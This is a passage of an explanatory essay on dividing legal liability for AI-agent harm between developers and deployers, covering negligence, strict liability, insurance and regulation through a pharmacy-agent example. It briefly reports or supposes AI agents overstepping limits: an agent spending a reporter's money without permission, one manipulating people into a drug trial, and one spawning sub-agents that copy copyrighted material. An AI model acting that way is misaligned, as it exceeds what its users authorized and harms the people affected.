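In both cases, the trucking company could bear almost the entire loss despite having only 40% of the fault. The developer might not succeed, because many US courts require very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence. Some also refuse to enforce caps for gross negligence, and the test results that the developer ignored could be evidence of that. A large customer might have negotiated a higher cap, or an indemnity that covers only its own mistakes.

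Colorado's ban on indemnities would not help the trucking company, because the cyclist's claim is not about discrimination. If the trucking company goes bankrupt, though, the developer would have to pay its $6 million share under several liability, or the full $10 million under joint and several liability, with almost no chance of recovering any of it through its contract.

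## Which rule would make both parties take care?

The developer in the trucking example could have fixed its scheduling agent, and the trucking company could have kept checking the schedules. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, so how courts divide the cost of one accident affects what companies do before the next. Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of harm and prevention.

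The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) asked instead who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This description fits both a developer that knows about a flaw and can retrain its model, and a deployer that knows its customers and can switch the agent off.

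*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, in which case it would be wasteful for both to take precautions. With AI agents, the developer and the deployer can often each prevent only part of the harm.

### A pharmacy agent and two precautions

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to approve repeat prescriptions, and the agent's mistakes cause an expected $10 million of harm to patients each year. The developer can retrain the agent to question unusual doses, which costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm. The chain can have pharmacists check the riskiest approvals, which costs $1 million and prevents $3 million. The two precautions catch different mistakes:

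| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pharmacists' checks only | $1 million | $7 million | $8 million |
| Retraining only | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Both | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The chain spends less for each dollar of harm it prevents, but the developer prevents more harm, so it isn't clear which of them is the cheapest avoider. The best result requires both to act.

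Now suppose the law makes the two companies pay for all the harm, in fixed shares, however careful they were. Each company compares the cost of its precaution with the reduction in its own bill:

| Developer's share | Developer's saving from retraining (cost $2 million) | Chain's saving from checks (cost $1 million) | Who acts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | $0 | Developer only | $7 million |
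| 50% | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | Both | $5 million |
| 30% | $1.5 million | $2.1 million | Chain only | $8 million |

If the developer bears all the liability, the pharmacy chain has no financial reason to pay for pharmacists' checks. Splitting liability equally gives both companies enough reason to act. If the developer bears only 30%, retraining isn't worthwhile for it, and the result is worse than when it bears all the liability.

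The developer acts if its share is above 40%, which is the cost of retraining divided by the harm it prevents. The chain acts if its share is above one-third. Both therefore act if the developer's share is between 40% and about 67%, so a court doesn't need to find an exact percentage. Tesla's 33% share in *Benavides* would have been too small here, though the punitive damages in that case would have more than made up the difference.

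### When no split works

If retraining cost $4 million, it would still be worth doing, because it prevents $5 million of harm. But the developer would retrain only if it were liable for more than 80% of the harm, and the chain would still take care only if it were liable for more than a third. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split would give both companies enough reason to take care.

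Shavell shows that this problem arises generally when companies act independently and can choose how much care to take. A company that pays for half the harm gets only half the benefit of each extra precaution, so it might run a test that prevents harm worth three times the test's cost but skip one that prevents harm worth one and a half times its cost.

A negligence rule can solve this problem, because a careless company faces the whole loss if the other was careful. If the pharmacists do their checks, a developer that skips the $4 million retraining would have to pay for the remaining $7 million of harm, so it retrains the agent. Once it has, the chain would have to pay for $5 million of harm if it skipped its $1 million of checks, so it does them. Both companies take care, which no fixed split would have achieved.

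However, the court has to know which precautions were reasonable. It might recognize that pharmacists should check large doses but not know whether another month of training the model would have helped. Negligence also leaves patients to bear the remaining $2 million of harm, because neither company was careless.

That gap affects whether the companies should use the agent at all. At the original costs, if the agent earns the two companies $4 million a year before they spend $3 million on precautions, they make $1 million but patients lose $2 million. The companies would keep using it under negligence, but under strict liability they would stop or look for a safer agent.

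A combined rule could make the developer strictly liable but let it pass the loss to a deployer that failed to take reasonable care. The chain would pay for checks to avoid that loss, the developer would retrain the agent to reduce the damages it owes, and patients would receive compensation. Shavell describes a similar rule for accidents in which victims can also take care. The court would need to judge only the deployer's precautions, which are usually easier to understand than how a model was trained.

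Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would similarly share liability between developers and deployers, and thinks strict liability is probably right for developers of highly complex systems such as self-driving cars. Deployers would face a duty of care that increases with what they know about the system. For example, a doctor who knows that a diagnostic tool misses small tumors would have to check its negative results more carefully than a doctor whose supplier had withheld this information.

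A rule that places more responsibility on better-informed deployers gives developers a good reason to inform their customers. It also tempts developers to send every pharmacy a 200-page list of possible failures, which few pharmacies would have the time or skill to use.

### When bargaining repairs a bad rule

Companies can sometimes correct a poor rule by contract. If the developer must pay for all the harm, the pharmacists' checks would save it $3 million and cost the chain $1 million. The developer could offer the chain a $2 million discount for doing the checks, and each company would be $1 million better off.

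The same is true if the developer's share is only 30%. Retraining would then save the chain $3.5 million and the developer $1.5 million, so both would gain if the chain paid half the $2 million cost. This is an example of the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase: if nothing prevents people from reaching a deal that benefits them all, they will reach it whichever legal rule applies.

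The deal works because the companies together pay for all the harm. If the law left patients to bear the harm, neither company would save money by preventing it. Patients could in theory pay the companies to take precautions, but they would first have to learn about the risk, find one another and negotiate with both companies.

Even two willing companies may struggle to agree. The developer needs a way to verify that pharmacists are checking prescriptions and not just clicking "approve". Both also need a reasonable idea of the risk, and Herbosch doubts that a developer can fully inform its customers about a system whose behavior it can't predict. A large hospital group might negotiate over tests and logs, but a single pharmacy would probably accept the developer's standard terms, including a liability cap that removes much of the developer's reason to retrain the agent.

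Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes using AI to solve some of these problems. Software acting for the developer and the customer would quickly negotiate a contract with terms that depend on the risk. A florist might get generous protection from the developer, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk itself. AI companies that took part would receive a shield against tort claims.

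This could make negotiation affordable for small deployers. A reader commenting on the essay raises the main objection, which is that a stranger injured by the agent has no contract with anyone. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. Most of the protection for bystanders would have to come from those minimum terms, because a florist and a developer have little reason to volunteer generous payments to strangers. Ball also accepts that the system would probably not cover catastrophes by itself.

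### Strict liability for developers

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already are. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases ask whether a driver was speeding or texting, but not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether the developer should have released the model at all.

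A negligence rule has a serious problem if the standard tests aren't good enough. A developer could follow every accepted practice, know that its safeguards would probably fail, and still avoid paying damages. Under strict liability, the developer would have to decide for itself whether to delay the release, and it knows more about the model than a court or regulator does.

Weil expects little harm to innovation, because developers would hold back only when the expected damage came close to the benefits. Herbosch's analysis suggests a weakness in this argument, because developers don't receive all the benefits of their products. If a self-driving system prevents a crash, the cyclist who would have been hit pays the developer nothing. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit could withdraw a system that does more good than harm. Herbosch suggests that insurance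 schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost.

**Small developers.** Strict liability also works poorly against companies that can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this affects their behavior. Suppose the pharmacy agent's $10 million of expected harm comes from a 10% chance each year of a $100 million disaster, and retraining halves that chance for $2 million. For a large developer that is fully liable, retraining reduces expected liability by $5 million, so it retrains. A startup with $30 million can lose only that much, so retraining reduces its expected liability by $1.5 million. That is less than the cost of retraining, so it doesn't retrain.

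Negligence works slightly better. If the pharmacists' checks have reduced the chance to 7%, a careless startup's expected loss is 7% of its $30 million in assets, or $2.1 million, which is just enough to justify retraining. With assets below about $29 million, negligence would also fail to justify it.

One remedy is to make a richer company liable for harm the startup causes. Shavell gives the example of holding a large contractor liable for a small subcontractor's accidents. If a pharmacy chain with billions in assets were liable for the startup's agent, it would insist on seeing test results before buying it. This is a strong argument against placing all the liability on developers, since the deployer is sometimes the only company with enough money to care about a large loss.

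A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the copies and can't charge risky customers more. Weil thinks the developer could still plausibly be liable for harm done with a modified copy. This risk could discourage developers from publishing useful models, and many who publish them earn nothing from the copies.

Liability can't cover some indirect effects of publishing a model. Weil gives the example of Meta's release of Llama 3.1, which may have helped rivals catch up with leading developers and so pushed those developers to rush their own products. Someone harmed by one of those rushed products could hardly sue Meta.

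No developer could pay for, or insure against, a disaster that killed a million people. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay compensation for those injuries, plus punitive damages for having created a system that might have done far worse.

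Punitive damages can account for larger catastrophes when small accidents give warning more often. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $1 billion per case. If there are 1,000 small accidents for each catastrophe, the damages could account for a catastrophe costing up to $1 trillion. With only 10, the limit is $10 billion.

Courts would have to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that never happened. Someone would also have to bring the case. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but if the company doesn't sue, a court will have no damages to increase.

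### Judging the agent's conduct

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would rely on objective standards rather than intent. Many laws depend on what a person intended, but an AI program may have no intentions in the human sense. If courts kept looking for intent, companies could avoid liability by letting software act for them. They would compare conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable actor, and hold the people and companies behind the program responsible for reducing its risks.

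If a pharmacy agent approved ten times the usual dose of a drug, a court could ask whether a careful pharmacist would have approved it. This test is a practical way to handle emergent misbehavior because the court wouldn't need to know what the agent "wanted."

The right comparison will change as AI improves. Herbosch argues that a doctor could be negligent for using an outdated diagnostic tool, even one that outperformed most human doctors, because a better tool was reasonably available. An objective standard also doesn't settle who pays. Once a court finds the approval unreasonable, it still has to decide whether the developer's training or the pharmacy's decision to drop its checks caused it.

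In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) offers a way to think about that second step. He compares AI agents to human agents, such as employees and brokers, who often know more than the people they work for and have some freedom in how they carry out instructions. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user may not know which methods the agent is using or when to step in.

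Applied to liability, this approach favors placing responsibility on whoever has the relevant information and can intervene. In the pharmacy example, the developer would be responsible for a hidden flaw in the model, and the chain for a suspicious approval on a pharmacist's screen. The approach matches the economic argument fairly well, because a company can't prevent a harm it doesn't know about or has no power to stop.

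The main danger is that deployers will stop monitoring. If liability depends on what the chain actually knew, it could reduce what it owes by canceling the pharmacists' checks and deleting the alerts. Courts could treat the decision not to monitor as careless in itself, as they could with developers that avoid testing.

Courts should also consider how much a person can realistically check. Kolt warns that monitoring may not work for agents that act at great speed and scale. If a pharmacist has to approve 3,000 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift, each one gets less than ten seconds. A developer that designs a product to be checked at that pace shouldn't be able to blame the pharmacist for missing a mistake. The pharmacy chain may share the blame if it chose the staffing.

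### Tracing each party's part

All these rules need evidence of what went wrong. *Operational Agency* proposes examining three features of the AI system: the goals it pursued, what it predicted would happen, and its safeguards. These would stand in for a human defendant's intent, foresight and care. Investigators would then draw a graph connecting the system's actions to the choices of developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. The AI system would not become a legal person or pay anything.

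In the proposal's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for this, and the developer can say that it sold a general tool. A graph could show who allowed the agent to create others, who gave them access to the material, and who could have limited the copying.

The pharmacy agent's logs might show that it predicted a dangerous drug interaction but approved the prescription because the developer had rewarded speed in training. They might also show that the pharmacy chain had turned off a warning screen. Such logs would be much better evidence than the two companies' accusations against each other.

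But a graph of connections doesn't show how much each one mattered, and an agent's prediction of danger doesn't prove that any person foresaw it. The developer may also hold most of the logs, or may never have kept them. The approach would work best if companies had a duty to preserve records and courts drew unfavorable conclusions when they failed to do so.

Sometimes the victim doesn't know there is a case to bring. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI, and who may never learn that AI was involved. In the pharmacy, a patient might blame a bad reaction on old age.

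This weakens the incentive to take care. If only 30% of injured patients can trace their injuries to the agent, a fully liable developer saves $1.5 million by retraining it, but retraining costs $2 million. Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the chance of being held liable. Here, that means multiplying each award by about 3.3, which would restore the full $5 million saving. This is reasonable when companies hide the harm, but a court would need a decent estimate of how many victims never sued.

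### What insurers can and won't do

Insurance pays victims when a company can't, and it can also make the company more careful. If the startup with $30 million and a 10% chance of causing a $100 million disaster had to buy full insurance, an insurer would charge it at least $10 million a year, or $5 million if it retrained its agent. Retraining would again be worth $5 million to the startup, even though it couldn't have paid the claim itself.

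Without such a requirement, the startup has little reason to buy full cover, because most of the premium would pay for losses beyond its own assets. Shavell also warns that compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't see how much care it takes. The startup would then pay the same premium with or without retraining, whereas without insurance it would have its own $30 million at risk.

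AI is also difficult to insure because many customers can have losses at the same time. Car insurers can rely on their customers not all crashing on the same day, but if 500 pharmacies use the same agent, one bad update could produce 500 claims within days. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually need a cap on what they might pay, and that people often overstate insurers' ability to monitor the companies they cover.

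Insurers have started to limit their coverage of harm from AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. These clauses are optional, so two pharmacies with similar-looking policies could have very different protection.

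Some insurers sell specialized cover instead. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a product in 2025 that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits an agent that gets worse after an update, but is less useful for a flaw that the initial assessment missed.

A liability rule that relies on a small deployer's insurance could leave injured patients without compensation if the policy excludes AI. But such an exclusion can also encourage caution, since a pharmacy that learns it isn't covered may keep its pharmacists' checks.

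### Should regulation come first?

A regulator could require the developer to retrain its agent and the pharmacy to check prescriptions, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that help decide between the two approaches:

| Factor | Favors liability | Favors regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than the regulator | The regulator knows more |
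| Ability to pay | Companies can cover the harm | The harm could exceed their assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify who harmed them | Companies would often escape suit |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so few cases arise | Compliance is cheap to check |

For AI agents, some factors favor liability and others favor regulation. Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favors liability. But some harms would be too large to pay for, and others would be too small or hard to trace for anyone to sue. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A lawsuit would cost far more than the eggs, even if thousands of customers had the same problem.

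Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should play a secondary role, and that regulation is the better choice if a government can have only one. Besides the problems of proof and payment, they point out that lawsuits can take years and usually end in settlements, so other companies learn little about what the law requires. Liability could also favor the company that most underestimates its model's danger, because that company will expect to pay the least in damages and may be the first to release its model.

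Weil replies that no regulator knows how to write rules that would make the most advanced models safe. This is persuasive for misbehavior that nobody has seen before, but less so for the pharmacy agent, because a regulator could require tests with known dangerous drug combinations. A regulator could also require logs, incident reports and a way to shut the agent down, none of which depends on predicting what will go wrong.

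Using both liability and regulation is usually better than relying on either one, according to *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. Regulators have imperfect information, and companies sometimes escape lawsuits or can't pay damages, so each approach makes up for some of the other's failures. For example, a regulator could set a minimum number of pharmacists' checks, while the threat of liability encourages a pharmacy chain to add more in a branch with many elderly patients.

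Haykel considers two further options. One gives companies immunity from lawsuits in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. The other is a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A fund would help a patient who can't prove whether the developer or the pharmacy caused an injury. But if every developer paid the same fee, retraining an agent wouldn't save its developer any money, so fees would have to rise with the harm each company's products caused.

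Immunity is riskier. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers who are safe from lawsuits once they meet a standard will have little reason to exceed it. They note that courts normally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defense. Under that approach, a developer could show a jury that its pharmacy agent had passed every required test, but the patient could still win by showing that the developer knew about a dangerous flaw the tests didn't cover.
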